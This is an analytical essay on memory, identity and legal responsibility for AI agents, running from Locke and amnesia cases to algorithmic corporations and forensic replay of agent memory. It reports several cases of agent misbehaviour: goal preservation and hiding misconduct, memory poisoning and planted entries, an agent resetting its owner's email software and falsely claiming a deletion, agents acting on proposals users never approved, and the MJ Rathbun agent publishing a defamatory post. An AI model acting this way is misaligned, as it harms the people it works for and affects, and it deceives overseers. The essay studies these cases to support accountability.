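John Locke gave memory this role in a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* explains, he used "person" as a forensic term, for assigning actions and the reward or punishment they merit. In his view, a person's identity extends as far back as their consciousness of past acts. If Socrates awake was never conscious of what Socrates asleep thought, then punishing the waking Socrates for it is as unjust as punishing a man for what his identical twin did. Locke also imagined two consciousnesses in one body, one active by day and the other by night, and counted them as two persons.

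On this view, if the clinic wiped Wren's memory in June, the patient would have no agent left to blame in September. Locke accepted that courts depart from this principle when they punish drunkards who remember nothing, because courts cannot tell real forgetting from pretence.

In a passage that edX reproduces in modernised English, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid described some strange consequences of basing personal identity on consciousness. If one consciousness could pass between thinking beings, twenty beings could be one person, and a being that lost the consciousness of its past actions twenty times could be twenty persons. Software routinely has its memory copied or erased. If the clinic copied Wren's memory into twenty new processes in April, each would count on this view as the sender of the March email, although none was running in March.

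Reid's best-known objection concerns a brave officer who was beaten as a boy for robbing an orchard, captured an enemy standard as a young officer, and became a general late in life. The young officer remembered the beating. The general remembered capturing the standard but had forgotten the beating. By Locke's test, the general is the young officer and the young officer is the boy, so the general must be the boy. But the same test also implies that the general is not the boy, because he does not remember the beating.

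Later philosophers repaired the theory by requiring only a chain of overlapping memories. If Wren's software discards 1% of its stored entries each day, only about 16% of the March entries are left after 180 days, and the one about the email is probably gone. But each day's memory still overlaps almost completely with the previous day's, so under the repaired theory this Wren is still the agent that sent the records. A full wipe would break the chain, and a stateless Wren would never form one.

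### Defendants who cannot remember

Courts have mostly declined to treat forgetting as an excuse. In 1959 Guenter Podola stood trial in London for murdering a police officer. His lawyers argued that he could not be tried because he remembered nothing of the events. No English defence had made this plea before, according to Brown's case note *R. v. Podola* (1960). The jury decided that the amnesia was not genuine. The appeal court held that even a genuine loss of memory "did not of itself render the appellant insane", as quoted in *Regina v Podola*, a summary of the case.

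The prosecution had warned that if memory loss prevented a trial, every drunk or concussed motorist would escape one. Brown replied that this assumed forgetful defendants were guilty. A motorist might have driven recklessly because a passenger threatened him, and concussion might have erased the only evidence of the threat. Brown objected that Podola might have been unable to defend himself. He did not argue that forgetting a murder would make Podola innocent of it. The Home Secretary refused a reprieve, and Podola was executed.

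David Maxwell-Fyfe, a British prosecutor, had taken the same position at Nuremberg, when the tribunal considered whether it could try Rudolf Hess, who claimed to have amnesia. According to PHDN's transcript *30 Nov. 45*, he told the judges that, to his knowledge, English law had never treated such amnesia as a bar to trial or punishment. Later that day Hess said he had been faking, which illustrates Locke's worry about pretence.

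That worry does not arise in *Robert Wilson v. United States of America*, a 1968 D.C. Circuit case, because the government conceded that the amnesia was real. Two men had stolen a car at gunpoint, robbed a pharmacy and crashed while fleeing from the police. One died, and the other, Wilson, fractured his skull and was unconscious for three weeks. He permanently lost all memory from the afternoon of the robberies until he woke, but was otherwise of sound mind.

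The court held that amnesia does not automatically prevent a trial, and sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether Wilson's trial had been fair. The judge had to consider how far the amnesia had stopped Wilson from helping his lawyer and from testifying, whether the defence could reconstruct the events from other sources, how much the prosecution had helped with that, and how strong the prosecution's case was. If there was a substantial possibility that Wilson could have established a defence without the amnesia, the judge should presume that he would have done so.

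The three judges disagreed about whether Wilson's trial was fair, but not about whether he could be held responsible. Judge Leventhal thought that Wilson could "rightly be held to account", whether he forgot because he was drunk or because he hit a tree. Judge Fahy dissented and compared the proceedings to trying a man in his absence, but he also wrote that the injuries would not relieve Wilson of responsibility if a fair trial were possible.

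Other courts have differed over the procedure. *Amnesia and Competence to Stand Trial*, a commentary on a later Seventh Circuit case, reports that the court declined to adopt the second, post-trial stage of the *Wilson* test. But in *United States v. Swanson*, a federal appeals court surveyed the question and found no court that had held that amnesia alone makes a defendant incompetent to stand trial.

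In *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered whether a state may execute a prisoner who cannot remember his crime. Vernon Madison was on death row for murder when several strokes left him with dementia and no memory of the crime, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's report on the ruling. By five votes to three, the court held that the constitution forbids executing a prisoner who cannot rationally understand why the state is doing it, but that forgetting the crime does not by itself prevent that understanding. Justice Kagan pointed out that people who cannot recall their first day of school would still understand if told that the school had sent them home for hitting a classmate. Route Fifty's *Is It Cruel and Unusual to Execute a Man With Dementia?* (2019) reports that she also said memory loss could combine with other impairments to prevent the required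 understanding. The court sent the case back because it could not tell whether Alabama had applied the right test.

These rulings weigh against the idea that responsibility requires memory of the particular act. In them, forgetting matters because it can weaken a defence or, together with other impairments, leave a prisoner unable to understand a punishment. For an AI agent, good logs could make up for much of the damage to its defence. The clinic could reconstruct the March email from its mail server, the list of tools Wren used and the notes it retrieved, much as Wilson's lawyer had to rely on outside evidence.

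The cases of Podola, Wilson and Madison are a limited guide to AI. Judges were partly concerned with deterring false claims of memory loss, and legal rules do not settle what people morally deserve. The three men also kept their bodies and most of their earlier lives, so the cases show that someone can be responsible despite a gap in memory, but not that something with no continuity at all could be.

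An AI agent's memory loss can also be deliberate. Judge Fahy stressed that Wilson had not meant to destroy his memory, but an operator can erase an agent's memory with one command. If erasure removed responsibility, operators could easily obtain acquittals for their agents.

### Dissociative identity disorder

People with dissociative identity disorder have two or more distinct personality states, often called alters, and recurrent gaps in memory. The disorder is the closest human parallel to several agents sharing one name, and Hu, Rong and Van Kleek use it as their main comparison. They report three legal treatments of it that the legal scholar Elyn Saks identified. The right-hand column applies each one to Wren.

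| Legal treatment | When one alter commits a crime | When one version of Wren leaks records |
|---|---|---|
| **Each alter is a person** | Only the alter that acted is responsible | Only the configuration that sent the email is responsible |
| **Alters are symptoms** | There is one patient, whose illness may affect responsibility | There is one agent, and the question is whether it was working properly |
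| **The body is the unit** | Whoever has the body answers for what it did | Whatever runs under Wren's account answers for what the account did |

Saks and Stephen Behnke argued that judging each alter separately fits criminal law best, because criminal liability depends on the offender's state of mind. Courts have moved between the three approaches without settling on one. According to Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, no jurisdiction has adopted a coherent statutory framework.

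Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke proposed three criteria for attributing responsibility across alters: continuity of memory, of character and of body. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek conclude that language model agents meet none of them. This conclusion is too hasty, because an agent with a lasting memory store meets the memory criterion at least partly, and a stateless agent with a fixed configuration has more continuity of character than most people. Neither agent has a body, but an account or a signing key partly serves the same purpose by giving investigators something to find.

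Hu, Rong and Van Kleek also think that responsibility is harder to settle for agents than for patients, because a patient's alters at least share a body. In one respect it is easier for agents, because the clinic can withdraw one configuration of Wren and leave the others running. A prison cannot hold one alter without holding the rest, so punishing the guilty alter also punishes any innocent ones.

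### Why memory is not enough

Memory alone does not make a system responsible. A car's crash recorder stores a detailed record of a collision, but nobody blames the recorder for it. Philosophers usually also require that a responsible agent had control over what it did and understood, or could have understood, what it was doing and why that mattered.

One common account says that an agent has control if it would have acted differently given a good reason to. This is unusually easy to test on software. Engineers could restore Wren's configuration from March, give it the same email with a clear sign that the attachment belonged to somebody else, and see whether it still sent the file. If it stopped every time, it would have had this kind of control. Understanding is harder to establish. Wren could correctly explain why medical records are private, but philosophers disagree about whether a system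 that produces such explanations understands them in the way blame requires.

A stored record of a past punishment also does not amount to remorse or fear. Remorse involves recognising an act as one's own and caring about the person it hurt, and fear involves dreading what may come. Wren could write apologies without feeling either, as in the "virtual jail" that Hu, Rong and Van Kleek imagine. The record might still make Wren check its attachments, and whether that is enough depends on what the punishment is for.

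### Four purposes of punishment

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek take four justifications for punishment from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (deterrence, retribution, incapacitation and rehabilitation) and argue that all four fail for language model agents. The answer is more mixed if one considers stateless models, stateful agents and models retrained by their developers separately.

Deterrence works through the prospect of a penalty, which is why parking fines deter drivers who have never paid one. A stateless Wren could likewise take account of a penalty described in its instructions, although Hu, Rong and Van Kleek think that frozen weights rule out deterrence because any fear an agent expresses disappears with its context. A stateless Wren is hard to deter mainly because it has little to lose. Its task ends when it sends the reply, so a fine next month cannot interfere with its work. A stateful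 agent with unfinished projects and a budget has more at stake.

Retraining changes a model's dispositions directly, so the new version may behave better without expecting any penalty. Arbel and colleagues describe goal preservation, in which an AI resists changes to its goals because it foresees that a changed system would no longer pursue them. The prospect of retraining gives such an AI a reason to avoid misconduct, but also a reason to hide it.

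Retribution gives offenders the suffering they deserve. If AI systems cannot suffer, it cannot apply to them, with or without memory. If some can, retribution requires that the system that suffers be the same one that committed the offense. Retraining would then raise a problem that imprisonment does not, because the retrained system may not be the one that committed the offense.

Incapacitation stops an offender from doing further harm. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek object that anyone can restart the same configuration seconds after an instance is deleted. That is true of a single instance, but a developer that controls all the copies can withdraw a model version everywhere at once, and a clinic can revoke Wren's access to patient files. Incapacitating a stateful agent takes more work, because a harmful note may survive in backups and other copies. Retraining incapacitates the old version only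 if nobody keeps running it, which no developer can ensure after publishing the weights. An agent doesn't have to be responsible to be incapacitated, since people also lock up dangerous dogs and shut down faulty lifts.

Rehabilitation means reforming the offender. A stateful agent can store a correction in memory, but a stateless model needs somebody to rewrite its instructions to retain one. Retraining can produce the deepest change, but Hu, Rong and Van Kleek regard it as a technical process that operators carry out, without the moral growth expected of rehabilitation. If only future conduct matters, whether the change lasts is more important than whether it involves moral growth.

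So persistent memory helps with deterrence and a modest form of rehabilitation, does not help with retribution, and complicates incapacitation. The strongest case for sanctioning AI agents therefore relies on deterrence.

### Anna and Betty

Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will have to govern agents directly because owners cannot prevent all the harm their agents do. They compare an agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Walmart should pay if a manager ordered the killings or could easily have prevented them. But Walmart cannot watch every employee all the time, whereas the killer knows the plan and can prevent the crime by not committing it. A legal system that could punish only Walmart could not punish the person best able to prevent the killings.

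They see the owners of AI agents in the same position. An agent that plans a poetry reading chooses the venue, guests and date, and handles problems its user never hears about. Checking every decision would defeat the purpose of delegating them. The agent's goals also come from a mix of training, instructions and memories that no human fully controls.

Arbel and colleagues say that incentives do not depend on fear, in reply to the objection that software feels none. Even *E. coli* bacteria change course when the nutrients and toxins around them change. A competent system pursuing a goal will tend to avoid penalties that make the goal harder to reach, whether or not it is conscious. Their online simulation lets readers change the legal incentives and watch language models adapt. This makes the idea plausible, but adapting to a payoff in a simulation is easier than giving up an immediate gain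 because of a lawsuit that may come next year.

Penalties also have to fall on the entity that has the goal. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either of them behaves badly. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law needs to treat the twins separately.

In a second version of the story, each twin is satisfied as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's crimes to keep Betty free, and she may give Betty all her property so that no court can seize it. Punishing only the guilty twin would fail here too, so the law has to treat the two as one agent and punish both.

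The two copies of Wren could be like either pair. If each pursues only its own branch's work, a penalty should fall on the branch where the leak happened. If both pursue the success of the whole clinic, one could take on all the risky tasks and accept suspension while the other carried on. The clinic cannot tell which case applies by comparing the copies' memories, since copies with identical memories may still care about different things. Arbel and colleagues therefore think sanctions require thick identity, even though it makes agents difficult to count.

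### The algorithmic corporation

One proposed solution is to create a legal unit called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, and let AI agents organize themselves into these units. Humans would own each A-corp, and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. A public registry would record its human owners and any change of ownership.

The company would act through cryptographic keys. Its managing agent would hold a master key and could issue limited permissions to others. One instance might be allowed to read network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. Other parties would check each permission before dealing with the agent. Anything done with a valid permission would count as the company's act, so the company could not escape a claim by blaming a subagent that no longer exists. The signatures would also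 make it possible to trace the act back to the owners.

The incentive rests on what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis, which holds that an agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, whatever they are. If the company holds those resources, paying damages reduces what its agents can achieve. The managing agent therefore has a reason to give broad powers only to systems that share its goals, and to watch the others. Companies that choose badly will waste their assets and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect that the surviving companies will, over time, behave like single agents with coherent goals, without anyone having to inspect their internal workings.

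If this worked, it would weaken the link between memory and responsibility. Many short-lived stateless instances could work inside the company, and none would need a stored memory of a fine, because the company's smaller bank balance would constrain later instances. The balance would be a form of persistent state that an agent could not easily edit.

*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, discusses a bill that Argentina's government sent to its Congress on 29 May 2026. The bill would create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents, which would have to carry the word "Automatizada" in their names and pay from their assets for harm their agents cause. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, who wrote the post, support the principle but point out that the bill requires no registry, keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim might not be able to find the company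 responsible.

### Empty companies and absent owners

An obvious way to defeat the scheme is to leave the company with too little money to pay for the harm it does, making it what lawyers call "judgment-proof". Suppose an A-corp can gain $8,000 from an act that does $1 million of harm, and victims trace half of such acts to the company responsible. A company that could pay the full $1 million would expect to lose $500,000 and would refrain, but one with only $10,000 would expect to lose $5,000 and would go ahead.

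Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay personally when they leave a company with too little capital, mix its money with their own or use it to hide fraud. They want courts to apply these rules aggressively to A-corps. They also expect customers to avoid companies that could not cover their losses. This protects people who can choose which companies they deal with, but not a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car. Partly for this reason, Arbel and colleagues think the law will eventually have to make registration compulsory for agents that deal with the public.

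Requiring a minimum amount of capital would help, but deterrence and compensation require very different amounts. In the example, any amount above $16,000 would make the act unprofitable. If the harm happened anyway, the victim could be left with almost $984,000 in losses. Compulsory insurance could cover those losses, although charging every company the same premium would weaken the incentive to be careful.

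Human owners might also use the company to avoid blame. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally risk only what they have invested. They argue that it would encourage people to register their agents, and that making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented deters nobody. Owners would remain liable for wrongdoing they ordered, as would people who negligently built a harmful system. If experience showed that owners were escaping liability too easily, legislators could remove the limit.

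The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned, in response to the Argentine bill, that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to the economic and political system. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib give both much the same answer, that AI agents are entering the economy regardless and that a registered company with known owners and assets is easier to control than a swarm of anonymous agents.

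Damages deter an agent only if it expects to use the company's assets for its own goals, but the owners can take those assets out as dividends. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that owners might pay agents a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the company's money as they wish. Without such an arrangement, a fine would mainly affect the owners, and the A-corp would differ from an ordinary company only in having better records.

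The prediction that A-corps will become coherent agents is also untested. Human companies can survive for years with managers who work against one another, and an agent could do great harm before competition removed its company. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek call the A-corp proposal a constructive complement to their own view, but they think it would create a stable subject at the level of the operator and leave the agent itself unaccountable.

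### The responsibility gap and the retribution gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. On his account, makers and operators can fairly be held responsible only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that changes its own behaviour may cause harm that none of them could foresee or control, and the machine cannot properly be held responsible either, so nobody is responsible for that harm.

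Memory can widen this gap, because the supplier cannot test in advance what each clinic's Wren will learn from that clinic's email. Memory therefore weakens the makers' control over an agent, even though it also makes the agent easier to deter. This does not excuse the makers entirely, because a supplier that sells a thousand learning agents can foresee that some will learn badly, even if it cannot tell which. It can be held responsible for selling them without safeguards.

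An A-corp would fill part of the gap by providing someone who can pay and, if the theory is right, by giving its agents a reason to take care. It would not show that anyone was to blame, and Arbel and colleagues do not claim it would.

The philosopher John Danaher identified a separate retribution gap in 2016. When a robot causes serious harm, people want to punish somebody who deserves it, but the robot cannot deserve punishment and the humans behind it may have done too little wrong. Consistent with this, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek cite a survey of 3,559 people in which participants wanted to punish AI systems, yet recognised that doing so would achieve neither deterrence nor retribution.

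Compensation cannot close this second gap, because a patient can receive every dollar owed and still feel that nobody has answered for the leak. One response is to give up on retribution in such cases. But people may instead punish whichever human is closest to the machine, whom Hu, Rong and Van Kleek call a "moral crumple zone". At the clinic, that could be the receptionist who gave Wren access to the mailbox in January and never saw what it stored afterwards.

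## Tracing a harmful act to whoever shaped the memory

An investigator has to establish what happened before anyone can judge whether the receptionist deserves any blame. If Wren is stateless, the investigator can usually reconstruct the act from the incoming email, Wren's configuration and its reply, and can run the same input again. If Wren has memory, the cause may be a sentence that a patient, a supplier, the memory software or Wren itself added months earlier, in a conversation that nobody has connected with the harm.

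### An invoice paid to the wrong account

Suppose the clinic also lets Wren pay its bills. On 3 February, a dental laboratory writes that it has sold invoice 118 to a finance company and asks the clinic to pay that invoice into the finance company's account, ending in 4471. Wren correctly does so and saves the note "Dental lab: pay to account ending 4471." Eight months later, the laboratory sends a new invoice for $6,200 that lists its own account number. Wren sends the money to the account ending in 4471. The finance company has since gone bankrupt, so the clinic may never recover the money.

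| Step | What happened | Who controlled it | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Writing** | Wren's note left out that the request covered only one invoice | The laboratory, which worded the email, and Wren's supplier, which wrote the instructions for taking notes | The email, and a dated copy of the note that links to it |
| **Checking** | The software saved the note without asking anyone | The supplier, which made approval optional, and the clinic, which left it off | The approval setting in February |
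| **Summarising** | In June, a background process merged the note into a profile of the laboratory and dropped its date and source | The company that makes the memory software | The text before and after the merger |
| **Retrieval** | In October, the software gave Wren the profile but not the February email | The same company, whose search method ranked the entries | The list of entries in Wren's context for that run |
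| **Action** | Wren trusted the profile over the number on the invoice | The model's developer and the supplier, who shaped how Wren resolves conflicts, and the clinic, which let it pay up to $10,000 without approval | Wren's payment request, the clinic's permission settings and the bank's record |

At least five parties had some control over the result, and which of them must pay is a legal question. The email and the bank's record exist whether or not Wren has memory, but the records of the steps in between exist only if someone designed the software to keep them. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to audit an agent's memory after a harm and notes that systems do not always log which entries the agent retrieved. Its fallback is to run the same search again, which works only if neither the store nor the search software has changed since October.

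The note's provenance would have linked the October payment to the February email, but the June merger removed it and left a profile with no visible author. Ding and colleagues include preserving provenance among five rules that stored state should follow throughout its life. But the 435 works they classified focus more on storing and retrieving information than on governing it or recovering from errors.

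The February email could also have come from a fraudster posing as the laboratory. The October transcript would look the same, because a planted entry can take effect long after the fraudster has gone. To tell a fraud from a badly summarised request, the investigator needs the original email and the mail server's data about the sender.

### Why reading the transcript is not enough

An investigator who blames the step where the harm occurred can miss its cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a malicious message that induces a customer-service agent to issue a refund. The agent makes the decision one step before it issues the refund. On Who&When, a benchmark in which a judge has to name the step that caused a failure, the best accuracy was only about 14%. Newer models may well do better, but *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov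 and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that a transcript does not distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it, and a better judge cannot remove that limitation.

They illustrate this with ActBench, a collection of recorded agent runs, many of which include an attack. In 84.9% of the successful attacks they could classify, the harmful text had reached the agent through an online service and not a local file. The benchmark's designers had put the harmful text in a service in 84.6% of the tasks, so the high share does not show that services are the more dangerous route. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15 (95% interval 0.63 to 2.02), so the data did not show a difference in either direction. The clinic could likewise wrongly blame the laboratory's profile if it found the profile in the context of every wrong payment and did not check whether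 it was also there for every correct one.

### Testing an entry by replay

A replay test compares how often the harm occurs with and without the suspect entry. The investigator restores Wren as it was in October, with the same model version, instructions, tools and memory, and gives it the invoice 20 times with payments simulated. The investigator then deletes the profile from a copy of the memory and runs the test another 20 times. Suppose Wren chooses the wrong account in 18 of the first 20 runs and 1 of the second:

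18/20 − 1/20 = 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85

The profile therefore raised the chance of a wrong payment by about 85 percentage points. With so few runs, the 95% interval is wide, from about 58 to 93 points, but even 58 points would be a large effect. One run with the profile and one without would be much weaker evidence, because answers vary from run to run.

Tan and colleagues apply the same idea to every entry that the agent retrieved. If h measures how harmful an output is, the influence of an entry m is

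influence(m) = h(original output) − h(output after removing m)

They combine this with a second score for entries that contradict similar ones, rank the entries and delete the worst. They tested the method on memories that simulated attackers had corrupted. With GPT-4o answering questions, the attackers' success rate fell from 70% to zero. When the same number of entries were deleted at random, it was 74%. With a DeepSeek model, the method reduced the rate from 70% to 10%. The method became less effective when corrupted entries made up a larger share of the memory.

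Deleting an entry also shortens the context, which could itself change the result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe more precise comparisons. An investigator could correct the note so that it covers only invoice 118, replace it with an equally long note about something else, or insert it into a memory that never had it. The investigator could also keep the wording and change only the stated source, for example from the laboratory to the clinic's manager. In one experiment they cite, models openly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when its apparent source was changed.

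Replay is harder to interpret when several entries are responsible. Suppose the memory also holds a list of past payments that gives 4471 as the laboratory's account. If either entry is enough to misdirect the payment, deleting one changes little, and each scores near zero even though together they caused the loss. If both are needed, deleting either prevents the mistake, and each scores about 0.85. The investigator therefore has to test deleting entries in groups as well as one at a time, and ten retrieved entries can be deleted in 1,023 combinations. Tan and colleagues added their second score partly because replay is weaker in such cases.

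An entry can also have effects outside the memory. If Wren used the profile in June to overwrite the laboratory's details in the clinic's accounting system, deleting the profile before an October replay would not prevent the wrong payment. The investigator would have to start the replay before the June overwrite.

Even restoring the October state is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each one five times. The five copies always matched one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, the differences disappeared. The experiment shows that replays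 can match one another without matching the original, but not how much such gaps matter for real agents, because it used a fixed script in place of a language model and the final outcomes never differed.

A clinic that rents its model from another company may be unable to reproduce a reply. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests to an externally hosted model, none of the four comparable replies matched, whereas a system they controlled reproduced all 34. The clinic can still compare rates, but if the developer has withdrawn the October model, it can test only a successor, which might detect the number on the invoice even though the old model did not. Replays also take time, so, as *DriftGuard* (2026) notes of such methods, they are better suited to an inquiry after the event than to a check while the agent is working.

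Even a successful test leaves open who put the entry there. The wording of the entry can be misleading on exactly that point.

### When memory misstates who decided

Suppose the profile reads "Clinic prefers to pay the lab at account 4471." Wren may have proposed that account, and the clinic's manager may have answered with a question about the holiday rota, but the entry makes it look as if the manager chose it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell a proposal the user accepted from one the user ignored.

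Researchers wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement. In one, it offers to accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. The user makes this the default in one version of the conversation, but in another instead asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks, and the assistant should accept at once only in the first version. In other versions, the user limits the arrangement, revises it later or never receives the proposal. The researchers placed the scenarios in histories of 18 sessions, which gave 800 basic tests.

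An agent earned credit for a pair of conversations only if it acted when the user had accepted the proposal and asked first when the user had ignored it. An agent that always acted, or always asked, therefore could not score well. Across four models and four memory products, the best score was 23%. Even with the full conversation, agents scored only between 3% and 14%.

The researchers also examined where the evidence of acceptance was lost. The table gives the percentage of errors in each category.

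| Type of error | LangMem | Mem0 | MemOS | A-Mem | Full conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lost in writing** | 46 | 28 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| **Lost in retrieval** | 0 | 35 | 24 | 55 | 0 |
| **Wrong action with the evidence available** | 31 | 20 | 47 | 20 | 71 |
| **Wrong action without the evidence** | 23 | 17 | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| **Unresolved** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The products fail at different stages, so a clinic would need different records depending on which one it used. LangMem failed most often when writing memories. In one case, the assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors, and the user replied by asking when a passport would expire. LangMem stored "Prefers author-narrated audiobooks over celebrity-narrated editions" and falsely added that the user had once chosen one. All four models later bought an audiobook based on this preference without asking.

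A-Mem usually kept the evidence but did not retrieve it. A reply such as "make that the default" shares no words with a later invitation, so a search based on the invitation can miss the reply. When models had the full conversation, most errors occurred even though the evidence was available to them. In one such case, an assistant had proposed sending market reports to clients without approval, and the user had replied with a question about a basketball game. All four models later sent a report without asking. Chen and colleagues caution that these categories identify where the evidence disappeared or went unused, but do not establish what caused each error.

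They then tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each with two models. Of the ignored proposals that stayed in memory, Hermes recorded 97% as confirmed information or facts about the user with one model and 86% with the other. OpenJarvis recorded 98% and 100%. The agents retained only 22% to 65% of the ignored proposals, so roughly 19% to 63% of all ignored proposals ended up in memory with the user's apparent authority.

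With memory switched on, the agents carried out a larger share of ignored proposals, an increase of 4 to 14 percentage points. Unnecessary requests for confirmation fell by 6 to 24 points, which gave users some of the convenience memory is meant to provide. Limits on an arrangement often disappeared. OpenJarvis kept the limit in only 4% to 11% of the limited arrangements it stored, and Hermes kept it in 59% to 73%. Wren's note lost its limit in the same way, so an instruction about invoice 118 became a rule for every invoice.

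As a remedy, Chen and colleagues added a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, what it covers and the supporting words from the conversation. Before any consequential action, the software checks the ledger and then the original dialogue. With LangMem, this reduced unauthorised actions from 30% to 9% for a DeepSeek model and from 44% to 8% for a Qwen model. The ledger would also help an investigator, because it separates what the agent suggested from what the user approved.

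The conversations in this study were artificial, and the models were small. The distinction is also harder to draw with real users. In a sample of 395 proposals from actual chatbot conversations, users explicitly accepted 7%, ignored 24% and carried on as if they had agreed to 41%. An investigator cannot tell from a ledger whether a manager who carries on like this has authorised one payment or all later ones. But the results are reason enough not to treat an entry about what the user wants as the user's own testimony, and the investigator should look for the message in which the user said it.

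### Clear facts and unsettled responsibility

Even with good records, people may disagree about who was responsible. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks working with six agents and trying to make them misbehave (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model persistent memory, tools and messaging accounts. The agents had their own email and could change any file in their workspace, including their memory and operating instructions.

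In the first case, a researcher asked Ash, someone else's agent, to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after the researcher had twice approved a drastic alternative, it reset its owner's local email software and reported that the secret was gone. The owner had to reinstall the software, and found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

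Shapira and colleagues could describe this case in detail because they had the chat logs and the agent's session records. They still list five parties who might be at fault, without choosing among them: the researcher who asked, the agent that complied, the owner who set no access controls, the developers whose software gave the agent unrestricted access to the machine, and the provider whose training produced a model that could be pushed so far. They conclude that under current designs, responsibility can be neither clearly attributed nor enforced. The researchers made attribution harder than necessary by departing from OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against letting several people use one agent. They also collected striking cases rather than measuring how often such cases occur.

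Several of the cases show why an agent's own account is poor evidence. Ash told a researcher that it had deleted his name from its memory. It had removed the name from its files, but the current session still contained the conversation, and another researcher noticed that the claim was false. An agent called Mira announced that it had learned a lesson and would refuse certain requests in future, but nobody could find a record of this in its memory files. Someone posing as Ash's owner persuaded it to delete its persistent files, including its records of past interactions. The clinic would be wise to keep its main log somewhere Wren cannot write to.

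Tracing becomes harder still when agents influence one another. Without being asked, Ash gave another agent a set of rules that an outsider had tampered with. An investigator who had only the second agent's memory could trace the rules only as far as Ash. To identify the outsider, the investigator would also need records from Ash's owner, who might be a stranger with no reason to cooperate.

### The attack by MJ Rathbun

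In another case that month, the public could see what an agent had done but not who was running it. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement on GitHub, where the project keeps its code, and Shambaugh closed the proposal. Willison (2026) recorded on 12 February that the account replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The post, under the name MJ Rathbun, complained that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 February and lists the deployer as unknown.

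Shambaugh had no operator to question, so he examined the account's public activity, as he describes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the 1,100-word attack eight hours into that stretch. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is good evidence that software was doing the work, but someone could still have sent the agent one short instruction. At that stage, Shambaugh called the agent untraceable and asked whoever ran it to come forward with the history of its personality file.

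The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the agent a social experiment. The operator said they neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. When the agent reported a comment, their usual instruction was "you respond, dont ask me". They had also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. They left the agent running for six days after the attack.

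The operator published SOUL.md, the personality file that OpenClaw loads into the agent's context. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained an instruction not to let people or other AI systems intimidate it. The agent was also invited to revise the file as it learned about itself, and to tell the user when it did. The operator said they did not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed. If the operator wrote them, the attack followed from a person's careless instructions, but if the agent did, it may have followed from days or months of small edits that nobody reviewed.

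In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. Within the 75%, he thought the most likely explanation was that the operator supplied some of the combative lines and the agent added others. These are the estimates of one person, who was the target of the attack, but he set out the evidence for each possibility, including evidence against the explanation he favoured.

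A replay test could show whether the two lines make such an attack more likely. But outsiders don't know which model wrote the post or what else was in its context, and even a large effect would not show who added the lines. A dated history of the file could show that, and a complete log of the operator's messages could show whether the operator ordered the attack. Shambaugh had only the agent's public activity and the operator's unverified statement. He asked GitHub not to delete the account so that the record of this activity would survive. The operator probably holds any other records and, as Shambaugh points out, has an incentive to play down their own role.

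## How the law divides liability between developers, deployers and users

If Shambaugh had learned who ran MJ Rathbun, he could have sued that person but not the agent. AI systems are not legal persons, so they cannot owe damages or own anything to pay them with. Unless the law creates a new legal form, such as the algorithmic corporation, liability has to fall on the model's developer, the supplier that turns the model into a product, the deployer and the user. Courts mostly divide it among these parties under rules that predate AI. Several of those rules depend on facts that memory changes, such as when a product became dangerous and what its maker knew by then.

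### Defects that appear after the sale

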